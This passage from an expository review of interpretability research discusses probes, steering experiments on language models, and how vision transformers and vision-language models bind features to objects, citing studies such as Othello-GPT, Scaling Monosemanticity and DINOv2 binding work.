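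Later experiments answered part of this objection. Chen, Gan and colleagues, in *More than Correlation* (2023), intervened on spatial representations in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The edits affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that requires geographical information. Heinzerling and Inui, in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), edited vectors along a direction for year of birth. Before the edits, a model correctly said that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they moved the vectors further along the direction, its answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968.

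So these directions can causally influence a model's output. But reporting a year already encoded in a vector is simpler than computing the distance between two cities from their positions. Davis asked for the second kind of use, and success at the first doesn't guarantee it.

The city probes have a more basic limitation as evidence about individuals, because the input already contains the name "Dallas", which picks out the city before the network computes anything. The probe then recovers a property of that city. A text about two towns called Springfield would be a harder case, because the network would have to use context to keep their locations apart.

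### The Golden Gate Bridge direction

Some directions seem to correspond to one individual rather than to a property such as latitude. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at Anthropic looked for such directions in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by adding up a few directions from a very large collection. Nobody specifies in advance what the directions should mean. Researchers call all these directions features, even those for a single person or place.

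One direction was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to mentions of the bridge in other languages, including Japanese, and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. The direction therefore can't be just a detector for the English words, and its range of responses is evidence that it concerns the bridge itself.

The researchers then held the direction at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version that brought the bridge into conversations about almost anything. The later layers clearly respond to this direction. But such a value is far outside the range seen in ordinary use, and the result looks more like a strong bias toward a topic than a change in the model's information about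 one bridge.

Namesakes would be a stricter test than translations. The basketball player Michael Jordan, for example, shares his name with a well-known computer scientist. A direction that stands for the player should be active when a text calls him "the Bulls' number 23" and inactive when a text discusses the other Michael Jordan's research. Even a direction that passed this test would be poorly suited to recording changes to an object. Training fixes the direction for all texts, so if someone in a story paints the bridge blue, the network has to store that fact somewhere else and connect it to the bridge. A character newly introduced in the story has no such direction.

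In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found other directions, in Google's Gemma 2 models, that distinguish known athletes, films, cities and songs from unknown ones. Increasing a chat model's activation along the "unknown" direction made it refuse to answer questions about famous people, while doing the same with the "known" direction made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic describes similar edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which then said that Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize, played chess.

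These results convincingly show that the network uses the direction, but the direction represents being known, a property many individuals share. Two famous athletes would both activate it, so it fails the duplicates test.

### When removal and editing disagree with the probe

A probe can rely on parts of a network that the network doesn't need. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied this with four convolutional image networks. For each category, such as "bookcase", they sorted the units of a layer into 16 equal groups by how much more active a unit was for that category than for others and by how active it was overall. They trained a linear probe on each group, then switched the group off and counted how many places the right answer fell in the network's ranking of categories.

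Probes did best on units that were either much more or much less active for the category than for others. Switching off the much less active units did not affect the network's ability to identify the category. Switching off units that were both selective and highly active did the most damage. Removing one such group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of categories. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the units a probe relies on overlap only partly with those the network uses.

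The experiment removed whole units rather than probe directions, and it looked only at categories. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy does no harm. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a probe's weights as a guide to what the network needs.

Chawla and colleagues found a similar mismatch across layers. In a transformer trained on two versions of Othello, linear probes on layers 5 to 8 could identify which game was being played with about 90% accuracy. Pushing the activation vector towards the other game at layer 5 changed the predicted moves, but the same push at layers 6 to 8 had little effect, apparently because the network had already used the information that the probes could still decode.

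Successful edits can also be misleading. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may find these moves by a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal near the end. Editing the board in late positions still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The later layers evidently respond to the board, but this doesn't establish that the network needed the board to choose its original moves.

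In the worst case, an edit changes the network's output entirely through a part of the vector that normally has no effect. Suppose red pictures always produce the vector (1, 0, 1) and blue ones (−1, 0, −1), and the network outputs "red" if the third entry plus 1.5 times the second is positive. The second entry is always 0, so only the third normally matters. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) is always right because the first entry matches the colour, but the network ignores that entry. Subtracting the probe's weights from a red picture's vector gives (0, −1, 1), and the network stops outputting "red" only because the second entry has changed.

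We can now replace the part of a red picture's vector that lies along the probe's direction with the same part of a blue picture's vector. The new vector is (0, −1, 1), the network's total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and it outputs "blue", as predicted. The edit succeeded by changing the second entry, which never varies in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that edits can succeed this way in real language models.

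Removal gives a different result in this example. It turns the red vector into (0.5, −0.5, 1), for a total of 0.25, so the network still correctly outputs "red". By symmetry, it still outputs "blue" for blue pictures. A direction that passes the swapping test but fails the removal test is suspect, though a spare copy of the information elsewhere could produce the same pattern.

Better evidence comes from finding the parts of the network that normally read the information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Othello board by fitting short sets of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron's activity. In one layer, these rules explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule describes a line of squares that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally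 by one of "theirs" and one of "mine".

They switched off the neurons for one such line and looked at positions where that line made a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. In control positions, where a different line made the same move legal, this happened in 0.8% of cases. The network therefore uses these squares in its normal working, at least in part. But in about two thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so Othello-GPT must have other ways of finding legal moves.

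## Can a linear probe tell which features belong to the same object?

A probe on Othello-GPT doesn't need to match colours to discs, because each board square has its own probe and holds at most one disc. Objects in pictures have no such fixed places, so a network that detects red, blue, a square and a circle must also represent which colour goes with which shape. Whether a linear probe can recover this pairing depends on how the network's vectors store it.

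### Three codes for two scenes

Scene A, from the first section, contains a red square and a blue circle, and scene B contains a red circle and a blue square. The simplest way to represent either scene is to add up a vector for every feature of every object. Suppose a vector's four entries stand for red, blue, square and circle. The red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and the blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The red circle and blue square of scene B have the same sum, so no probe, however powerful, can tell the scenes apart. This is known as the superposition catastrophe, a term that *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* credits to a 1986 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg.

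A network can represent which features belong together by giving each combination of features its own direction. If the four entries stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, scene A is (1, 0, 0, 1) and scene B is (0, 1, 1, 0). A linear probe can then detect a red square from the first entry. But with 8 colours and 8 shapes, the network needs 64 directions for the combinations, compared with 16 for the separate features, and every further kind of feature multiplies the number again. What the network learns about red circles also doesn't carry over to red squares, because their directions are orthogonal.

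The pairing can also be stored in the products of entries. Suppose a vector has two entries describing the object on the left. The first is 1 if the object is red and −1 if it is blue, and the second is 1 if it is a square and −1 if it is a circle. Scene A then gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on which object is on the left, and scene B gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The product of the two entries is always 1 for scene A and −1 for scene B, so the vector contains the pairing. But a linear probe cannot recover it, because no weighted sum of the entries has the right sign in all four cases, as with black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

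| Code | Scene A | Scene B | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | fails | fails |
| One direction per combination | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | succeeds | succeeds |
| Pairing in products | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | fails | succeeds |

A quadratic probe can multiply pairs of entries in a vector before adding up the products. If a network computed these products itself and stored them in the vector, as in a tensor product representation, a linear probe would be enough.

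### Measuring binding information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, developed a way to measure how much information a network's vectors contain about which features belong to the same object. They describe each scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code, *F*, records which features are present, and the object code, *O*, records which combinations of features are present. Scenes A and B have the same feature code but different object codes. The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round.

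The binding information in a representation *Z*, which can be one activation vector or several, is the mutual information between *Z* and the object code:

*I*(*O*, *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Some of this information comes from the features alone, since a picture with nothing red in it cannot contain a red square. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate the binding information that the features don't explain:

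*I*(*O*, *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*, *Z*) − *I*(*F*, *Z*)

If scenes A and B are equally likely and no others occur, the object code has one bit of entropy and the feature code has none. The sum of features then carries no binding information, and the other two codes carry one bit each.

In a real network, researchers have to estimate *H*(*O* | *Z*) with a probe. The probe assigns a probability to the correct answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero and a probability of ½ gives a loss of one bit. Huang and colleagues show that the average loss equals *H*(*O* | *Z*) plus a nonnegative penalty for any difference between the probe's probabilities and the best ones available from *Z*. Apart from sampling error, an estimate of the binding information based on this loss can therefore be too low but not too high.

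With the product code, a linear probe can do no better than give both scenes a probability of ½. Its loss is then one bit, so the estimated binding information is zero when the true amount is one bit. A gap between linear and more powerful probes is therefore a clue to the format in which a network stores the pairing.

### What probes recover from DINOv2

The main experiment used computer-drawn pictures of objects in 8 possible colours and 8 possible shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each picture, the researchers picked 6 colours and 6 shapes at random. They then chose 18 of the 36 possible combinations, using every chosen colour and shape at least once, and scattered these objects without overlap. Knowing which colours and shapes are in a picture still leaves about 8 billion possible sets of objects, or 32.9 bits of uncertainty.

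They ran the pictures through DINOv2-Large, a predecessor of DINOv3, and trained a separate probe for each possible object. Each probe also received the correct labels for the objects earlier in the list. These labels matter because the presence of one object depends on which others are present. For instance, once 18 objects are labelled present, all the remaining ones must be absent. The test pictures used selections of colours and shapes that never occurred in training.

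| Probe | Input | Accuracy per object | Binding information recovered, beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | summary vector | 82% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | summary vector | 90% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | summary vector | 90% | 42.4% |
| Attention | all patch vectors | 99% | 94.1% |

The accuracy column overstates how well the linear probe does, since always answering "absent" would be right 72% of the time and the earlier labels also help. The 0.8%, however, is probably a little too low. For all three probes on the summary vector, Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information that a quadratic probe had found. A linear probe found less, and subtracting that smaller amount would raise the linear result to about 9%, still far below what the quadratic probe recovered.

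The deep network had four layers and about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic probe but did only slightly better. So most of the information about pairing that these probes could find in the summary vector seems to be in products of pairs of entries. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the quadratic probe's result, because its loss was almost the same on the test pictures (22.0 bits) as on the training pictures (21.4 bits).

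The researchers also tested how these products are organised, using a quadratic probe with one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape. To detect a red square, the probe takes a "red" reading and a "square" reading of the vector and multiplies them. It uses the same "red" reading to detect a red circle. This probe had a sixth as many weights, but the loss rose only from 22.0 to 24.4 bits. The summary vector therefore seems to represent combinations largely through reusable colours and shapes rather than 64 unrelated patterns.

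Several studies concluded that models like CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, treat a picture as an unordered bag of features. Huang and colleagues object that those studies relied mainly on linear probes, which would miss feature pairings stored in products.

The attention probe learns a query for each possible object, compares that query with every patch vector, and averages the patch vectors, giving the most weight to the best matches. A quadratic probe then takes this average as input. When the object was in the picture, the patch with the most weight almost always showed it.

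The attention probe's success at finding the right patch also limits what we can conclude from the 94.1%. A patch that covers the red square contains both the color and the shape because they are in the same place in the picture. By the data processing inequality, the raw pixels contain at least as much binding information as any layer of the network. The patch vectors may therefore have inherited much of the pairing from the layout of the image, and running the same probe on a random-weight baseline would help to show how much training added. Huang and colleagues also caution that their probes measure what information someone can decode, not what the model uses, and that the model's later processing may have no access to that information.

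The measure responds to conditions that should make binding harder. In computer-drawn 3D scenes, raising the camera so that objects hid less of each other increased the share recovered from 45.0% to 58.7%. For photographs, the share ranged from 39.9% to 47.0% across three models, but those estimates assume that objects occur independently, which is often false in real scenes. These comparisons used the summary vector joined to the average of the patch vectors.

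### Finding the object before reading it

The attention probe differs from the others in both its input and its design, so it isn't obvious which matters more. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) changed one at a time in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, using SigLIP, another network trained on images and captions. Each picture contained one target, a red, yellow or purple circle or upright triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these had the target's colour and others had its shape, but none had both. The probe had to identify the target's colour and shape.

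To check that the probe was responding to the target, the researchers also tested it on edited copies in which the target's colour or shape was swapped with another object's. The swap leaves the total number of red things, circles and so on unchanged, so a code that only sums features would be the same for the original and the copy. A probe got credit only if it was right about both, and guessing would achieve this 2.8% of the time.

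| What the linear probe received | Right about both pictures |
|---|---|
| Summary vector | 2.8% |
| Average of all patch vectors | 2.8% |
| Patch vectors weighted by a trained attention step | 94.1% |
| Average of the patch vectors at the target | 99.3% |

Linear probes on the summary vector were perfect when the target was alone in the picture, so the difficulty came from the other objects. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer hardly helped, reaching only 3.2% on the summary vector. The attention step had only one query vector to learn and was not given the targets' locations. A linear probe can therefore read an object's colour and shape together if something else has found the object first.

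Averaging hides the target because the target is small. If an edit changes 9 of the 729 patch vectors, the average of all 729 moves only 1/81 as far as the average of those nine. The overall average also varies with every other object in the picture. By the researchers' measure, irrelevant changes affected the summary vector and the overall average about 7 to 15 times as much as changes to the target did.

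Without a way to find the target, the probes seem to have counted features across the whole scene. Increasing the number of decoys with the target's shape from one to three raised the accuracy of a probe on the averaged patches by 28 percentage points on unedited pictures. The same increase in decoys with the other possible target shape lowered it by 25 points. We would expect this from a probe that could read only a sum of features.

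Huang and colleagues recovered much more from a summary vector, but they used a different model, task and set of scenes. How much of the pairing a summary vector preserves evidently depends on such details.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tested photographs that showed two objects of the same kind in different colours, asking, for example, for the colour of the upper animal and then of the lower one. A probe with a hidden layer, using the summary vector, got both answers right for only 3.8% of pairs, compared with 2.3% for a probe that received only the questions. An attention step guided by the question raised the score to 17.0%, and marking the correct region raised it to 33.0%. That is still low, which the researchers attribute mostly to unreliable colour labels and objects with several colours.

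### Two faces in one picture

Kutluozen and colleagues found the same problem with cartoon faces. Each face has 15 adjustable properties, such as its position, the width of its mouth and the colour of its eyes. With one face in the picture, linear probes on a small DINOv3 model recovered these properties with an overall *R*² of 0.92. When the picture contained two independently drawn faces, which the researchers numbered from left to right, *R*² stayed below about 0.45 for every property.

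For comparison, suppose the vector held only the total of the two faces' values for some property, such as skin colour. If the two values are independent and vary equally, the best linear estimate of the left face's value explains half of its variation, an *R*² of 0.5. Scores below 0.45 are therefore no better than a probe could get from a code that doesn't record which face has which value.

For face position, size and skin colour, a network with random weights did as well as the trained one. The random network failed on eye colour and on the shape of the eyes and mouth, which the trained network partly recovered. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that neither network binds properties to faces reliably under a single linear readout. The restriction to linear readouts matters because DINOv3 may store some of the pairing in products, as DINOv2 seems to.

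### When vision-language models mix up objects

A system that fails to bind features should sometimes report the right features on the wrong objects. People make these errors too, and psychologists call them illusory conjunctions. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of someone who looks at a red circle and a blue square but sees the two colours the other way round. According to Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, people normally avoid these errors by attending to one location at a time and joining the features they find there.

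Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, make similar mistakes. According to Huang and colleagues, *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that a model described scenes less accurately when more of the objects shared features.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, measured binding errors in seven models. They collected 524 images with groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and asked 9,580 questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted a wrong answer as a binding error if it was correct for another object in the group. Gemini-3.5-Flash made binding errors on 5.8% of all questions and Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3%. The rates for five smaller open models ranged from 13.7% to 34.0%. Stronger models have come out since the study, which dates from August 2026.

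In about 80% of the binding errors, the model picked an object next to the correct one. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete with each other. But most of the groups had only three members, so a model that picked a wrong object at random would pick a neighbour roughly 60% of the time. The model does favour neighbours, but less strongly than the 80% suggests.

Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with binding. If a model mistakes a dark blue car for a black one, that is an ordinary colour error, but it is counted as a binding error if there is a black car in the group. When the researchers cropped the picture to show little besides the object in question, Gemini's rate of binding errors on the relevant questions rose from 7.2% to 9.0%. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell from 34.3% to 15.2%, which is better evidence of trouble with binding, because removing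 the other objects helped.

The poor results for summary vectors cannot fully explain these errors, because vision-language models commonly receive all the patch vectors. LLaVA, for example, passes them to its language model. If the patch vectors encode which features belong to the same object, at least some of the errors must come from how the rest of the system uses those vectors.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in the model Qwen2.5-VL. They showed it single coloured letters, averaged each letter's patch vectors over 81 positions, and compared the averages for 16 combinations of colour and letter. Combinations that shared a feature, such as a green T and a green L, were more similar than combinations that shared none, such as a green T and a red H. This would not be expected if every combination had its own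 unrelated direction. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared features and at 0.63 with the one expected from separate combinations.

The researchers then had the model search for a target among many other letters. It attended mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape, and the researchers think this causes the binding errors. The attention pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model could attend to similar letters and still answer correctly.

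The training experiment is more persuasive. One version of the model learned to answer directly, and another learned to list the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before answering. Both found a single target almost perfectly, but only the listing version still did well when there were more targets, even though extra targets should make the task easier. In a counting task, both versions trained on pictures of up to 10 objects. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the listing version continued to do well.

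Molmo's developers had already trained the model to point at objects by writing their coordinates. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moved from one object to the next as it wrote the coordinates. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The model therefore uses this attention to select objects.

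Asking a model to list the objects first is less reliable than training it to do so. In Xu and colleagues' tests, such a prompt reduced binding errors from 14.0% to 9.7% for InternVL3 but slightly increased them for LLaVA-1.5, whose accuracy also fell sharply.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, also trace binding errors to how models track location. They report that vision-language models bind features with a spatial index that does not depend on what the objects look like, and that errors occur when this mechanism fails. This index resembles the one Pylyshyn proposed for human vision, and is closer to an object token than a direction for "red square" is.

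### Two identical red squares

A perfect score on Huang and colleagues' measure would not show that a network represents individual objects. The object code records whether the picture contains a red square, so a picture with two identical red squares has the same code as a picture with one. A probe that recovered the code perfectly would therefore fail the duplicates test. The experiment doesn't include duplicates, because its 18 objects are always different from each other. It tests whether a network represents combinations of features, such as "red square", which describe kinds of objects rather than individual ones.

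Huang and colleagues require that no two objects have exactly the same features, and they suggest using location to tell similar objects apart. If we divide the picture into nine regions and count the region as a feature, a red square at the top left and a red square at the bottom right become separate entries, and the number of possible objects grows from 64 to 576. Like a code with a slot for each position, this code can pass the duplicates test but fails the persistence test, because a square that moves to another region changes entries.

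The questions about the upper animal and the leftmost car also identify their objects by location. They test whether a system can find the features at a described place. A system must do this to answer questions about a particular object in a still picture, but it can do so without following that object over time. To test whether a system can follow an object, a researcher could show a film in which two identical red squares cross paths and one then turns blue, and ask whether the blue square started on the left or the right. The final frame does not contain the answer, so no probe on DINOv2's vectors for that frame could find it.

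## Do vision models mark which parts of an image belong to one object?

Even in a still photograph, a bus that fills a third of the frame covers hundreds of patches, some showing windows and others wheels. To treat the bus as one object, a vision transformer has to record somehow that these patches belong together. This differs from recording which colour goes with which shape, which Huang and colleagues measured, because two patches of the same object can have no visible feature in common.

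Li and colleagues trained probes on DINOv2 and other vision transformers to predict whether two image patches belong to the same object.

### Five probes for pairs of patches

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. Li and colleagues divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. In each round of training, they drew 64 patches at random from every photograph, which gives 2,016 pairs per photograph. Most pairs come from different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

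They compared five kinds of probe, each of which takes the activation vectors of two patches, *x* and *y*, from the same layer:

| Probe | How it computes its answer |
|---|---|
| Linear | adds a weighted sum of *x*, the same weighted sum of *y* and a constant |
| Diagonal quadratic | multiplies each entry of *x* by the matching entry of *y*, then takes a weighted sum of the products |
| Full quadratic | does the same with the products of every entry of *x* and every entry of *y* |
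| Object class | predicts a category for each patch, then computes the probability that the categories match |
| Object identity | assigns each patch to one of ten numbered objects, then computes the probability that the numbers match |

The numbering of objects in a photograph is arbitrary, so when training the identity probe, the researchers accepted whichever numbering best fitted the outlines.

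On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. It reached 90.2% accuracy at layer 18 of 24, with nearly two thirds fewer errors than always answering "different". The diagonal version did less well, which suggests that the information is spread over combinations of entries rather than confined to a few. The class and identity probes also did worse than the full quadratic probe. The linear probe did clearly worse than either quadratic one, and Li and colleagues take this to suggest that the network represents the relation in a quadratic form.

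### Why the linear probe must fail

The linear probe would have failed whatever the network's vectors contained. Suppose a picture has two objects, A with patches *a*₁ and *a*₂, and B with patches *b*₁ and *b*₂. Write *f*(*x*) for the probe's weighted sum of one patch's vector, so that its score for a pair is *s*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) + *b*. The scores of the two same-object pairs add up to

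*s*(*a*₁, *a*₂) + *s*(*b*₁, *b*₂) = *f*(*a*₁) + *f*(*a*₂) + *f*(*b*₁) + *f*(*b*₂) + 2*b*

and the scores of two mixed pairs add up to

*s*(*a*₁, *b*₂) + *s*(*b*₁, *a*₂) = *f*(*a*₁) + *f*(*b*₂) + *f*(*b*₁) + *f*(*a*₂) + 2*b*

These totals are equal. To classify all four pairs correctly, a probe of this kind would have to give both same-object pairs positive scores and both mixed pairs negative scores. The first total would then be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. Any such probe therefore gets at least one of the four pairs wrong.

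Using different weights for the two patches doesn't help, because each patch appears in the same position, first or second, in both totals. A more powerful *f*, such as a deep network, would still give equal totals, because the probe scores each patch separately and then adds the scores.

We therefore can't infer anything from the failure about how the network stores the information. A network could label objects as plainly as possible, with one entry that is 1 for every patch of A and −1 for every patch of B. A linear probe on a single patch could read this label without error, but a linear probe on pairs would still fail, because checking whether two labels match requires multiplying them, as with the disc colours in Othello-GPT.

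The full quadratic probe can in fact be written in terms of linear readings. Its score is equivalent to

*s*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *λ*ₖ(*u*ₖ·*x*)(*u*ₖ·*y*) + *b*

where each *u*ₖ·*x* is a weighted sum of one patch's entries, as in an ordinary linear probe, and *λ*ₖ is the weight given to that reading. The probe takes the same readings from both patches and multiplies them in matching pairs. Li and colleagues' training method favoured solutions with few important readings. They call the directions that these readings use the binding subspace, and treat a patch's position within it as a "binding vector" that shows which other patches it goes with.

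### Results for other models

Li and colleagues trained quadratic probes on seven models, all with the same division into patches:

| Model | Best accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 points |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet's category labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
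| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture, did far worse than the other models despite having much the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that training methods like DINOv2's produce object binding and that the transformer design alone does not. They also tried a simple rule that predicts whether two patches belong to the same object by applying a single threshold to the distance between them, apparently their distance in the picture. This rule was right 77.2% of the time, slightly more often than the probe on MAE.

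Two other studies cast doubt on the conclusion about MAE. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the same kind of probe on simple pictures of two identical blobs placed 5 to 12 pixels apart. It was 99.0% accurate for MAE and 98.7% for DINOv2, against about 50% by chance. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, tested pairs of patches from objects of the same category in ADE20K. They measured AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair (0.5 is chance). A version of MAE trained on COCO scored 0.836 and DINOv2 scored 0.833. Whether MAE seems to bind objects evidently depends on the pictures, the layer and the scoring.

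### Identical red cars

Li and colleagues tested the hardest objects to tell apart, exact copies, using a picture of four identical red cars lined up so that the grid cut each of them into patches in the same way. They subtracted the vector of each patch in car A from the vectors of the matching patches in cars B, C and D. Because matching patches look the same, the subtraction should cancel nearly everything except what distinguishes one car from another. The differences formed three clusters, one each for B, C and D, and three directions were enough to separate them.

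A code for position alone could produce the same clusters as a label for each car, because every patch of car B is displaced from its counterpart in car A by the same distance in the same direction. Li and colleagues count any such positional difference as part of the binding vector. They also prove that only position could separate exact copies, because a transformer computes identical vectors for two patches with the same pixels and the same position code. A model can legitimately mark objects by their position, but an object's label should be the same for all its patches, and each patch has a different position.

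A second picture showed two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In early layers, the probe linked patches that looked alike. In middle layers, it linked patches of the same vehicle, and in later layers it increasingly linked all the red cars to each other. By the last layer of DINOv2-Large, many pairs of patches from the two identical cars had scores near 1. This suggests that the network distinguishes identical objects in its middle layers but no longer does so by the end. A linear probe for a patch's coordinates also became markedly less accurate at layer 21. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to group patches and then discards it.

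### Shuffling the binding vectors

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues altered the vectors at layer 18. In one experiment, they shuffled the binding vectors among the patches of an image and left the rest of each patch's vector unchanged. In another, they used the objects' true outlines to move each patch's binding vector towards the average for its object.

They then retrained simple classifiers to mark out either categories (all the cars together) or individual objects (each car separately). They scored both by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by their combined area, as a percentage. For the shuffled versions, they also measured the training loss, which is higher when the network's outputs for different crops of the same picture differ more.

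| Change to the binding vectors | Categories | Individual objects | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | not measured |

Shuffling hurt performance on individual objects more than on categories, as we would expect if the binding vectors record which object a patch belongs to. The improvement from averaging is less informative because the researchers used the correct outlines, which put part of the answer into the vectors.

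The researchers also added and trained the classifiers themselves, so the classifiers' scores measure what can be extracted from the altered vectors. Only the loss measures the network's own processing. It rose by 9%, but shuffling almost any large part of the vectors might raise it. Shuffling an equally large part unrelated to objects, for comparison, would show how much of the increase is specific to binding.

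Attention provides some further evidence. In two examples from the middle layers, the probe's score for a pair of patches correlated with how much one patch attended to the other in the next layer. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.20, which account for only 3 to 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the signal "actively guides attention", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that they have not established a causal relationship between object binding and performance on later tasks. They also acknowledge assuming that the probe cleanly separates binding from other features.

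### The signal fades with distance

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can be highly accurate by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how far the signal reaches in DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large. The main probe was again quadratic, and the training set had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Singal then took pairs from the same object and measured how likely the probe was to link them at each distance. For layer 6 of DINOv3 the results were:

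| Size of object | 0–3 patches apart | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 | 22–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 patches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Over 64 patches | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The two rows are nearly the same except at the longest distances, where there are few pairs. The probability depends mainly on the distance between the patches, then, and hardly on the size of the object. Singal fits the decline with the formula

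*P*(*d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

in which *d* is the distance, *a* is the size of the part that fades, *λ* is how far it reaches and *c* is a floor that does not depend on distance. On photographs from COCO, *λ* was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, and the floor was about 0.43 and 0.42. For MAE, the probe was close to chance at the one layer Singal tested, so there was no signal to fade.

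The probe did worse on large objects, which contain more distant pairs. It recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of 2 to 4 patches but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more. These figures exclude different-object pairs, so a probe that linked every pair of neighbours would also score very well on small objects.

The probe also confused objects of the same class. For example, it was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at rejecting a pair from two different chairs than a pair from a chair and a table. The gap stayed about the same when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or from objects of similar size. A rule based on the similarity of the two vectors had a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similarity alone doesn't explain how much the trained probe relies on class. Singal concludes that the floor in the formula reflects class.

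That conclusion needs more support. The floor and the class gap rose and fell roughly together across depth, but Singal measured only four layers per model. To interpret a floor of 0.43, we would also need to know how often the probe links equally distant patches from different objects. Singal's results by layer also complicate what Li and colleagues found with their picture of red cars, where the confusion grew towards the last layer. In DINOv2, the class gap was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and was only 4.0 points at the end. However, Li and colleagues had only one constructed scene, and Singal calls the comparison of layers preliminary.

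The probe linked a patch on part of an object, such as a mug's handle, to the rest of the mug as readily as it linked two patches within the whole mug. This is expected, because its training labels came from outlines of whole objects, which include the handle as part of the mug. The probe did no better on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones of similar size. Without matching for size, it did 8 to 10 points better on the partly hidden objects, which tend to be larger.

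Singal repeated the distance test with other probes, including one described as linear, and the signal faded with all of them. The "linear" probe multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and takes a weighted sum of the products, which is what Li and colleagues call a diagonal quadratic probe. Singal also says their work shows that the relation is "linearly decodable", although what Li and colleagues call a linear probe cannot decode it. The two papers could easily seem to contradict each other because they use "linear" differently.

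### Object identity, or closeness plus class?

Singal argues that a faithful marker of identity would link any two patches of an object equally well at any distance. Since the probe doesn't do this, Singal describes the signal as short-range local coherence plus a weaker component that depends on the object's class.

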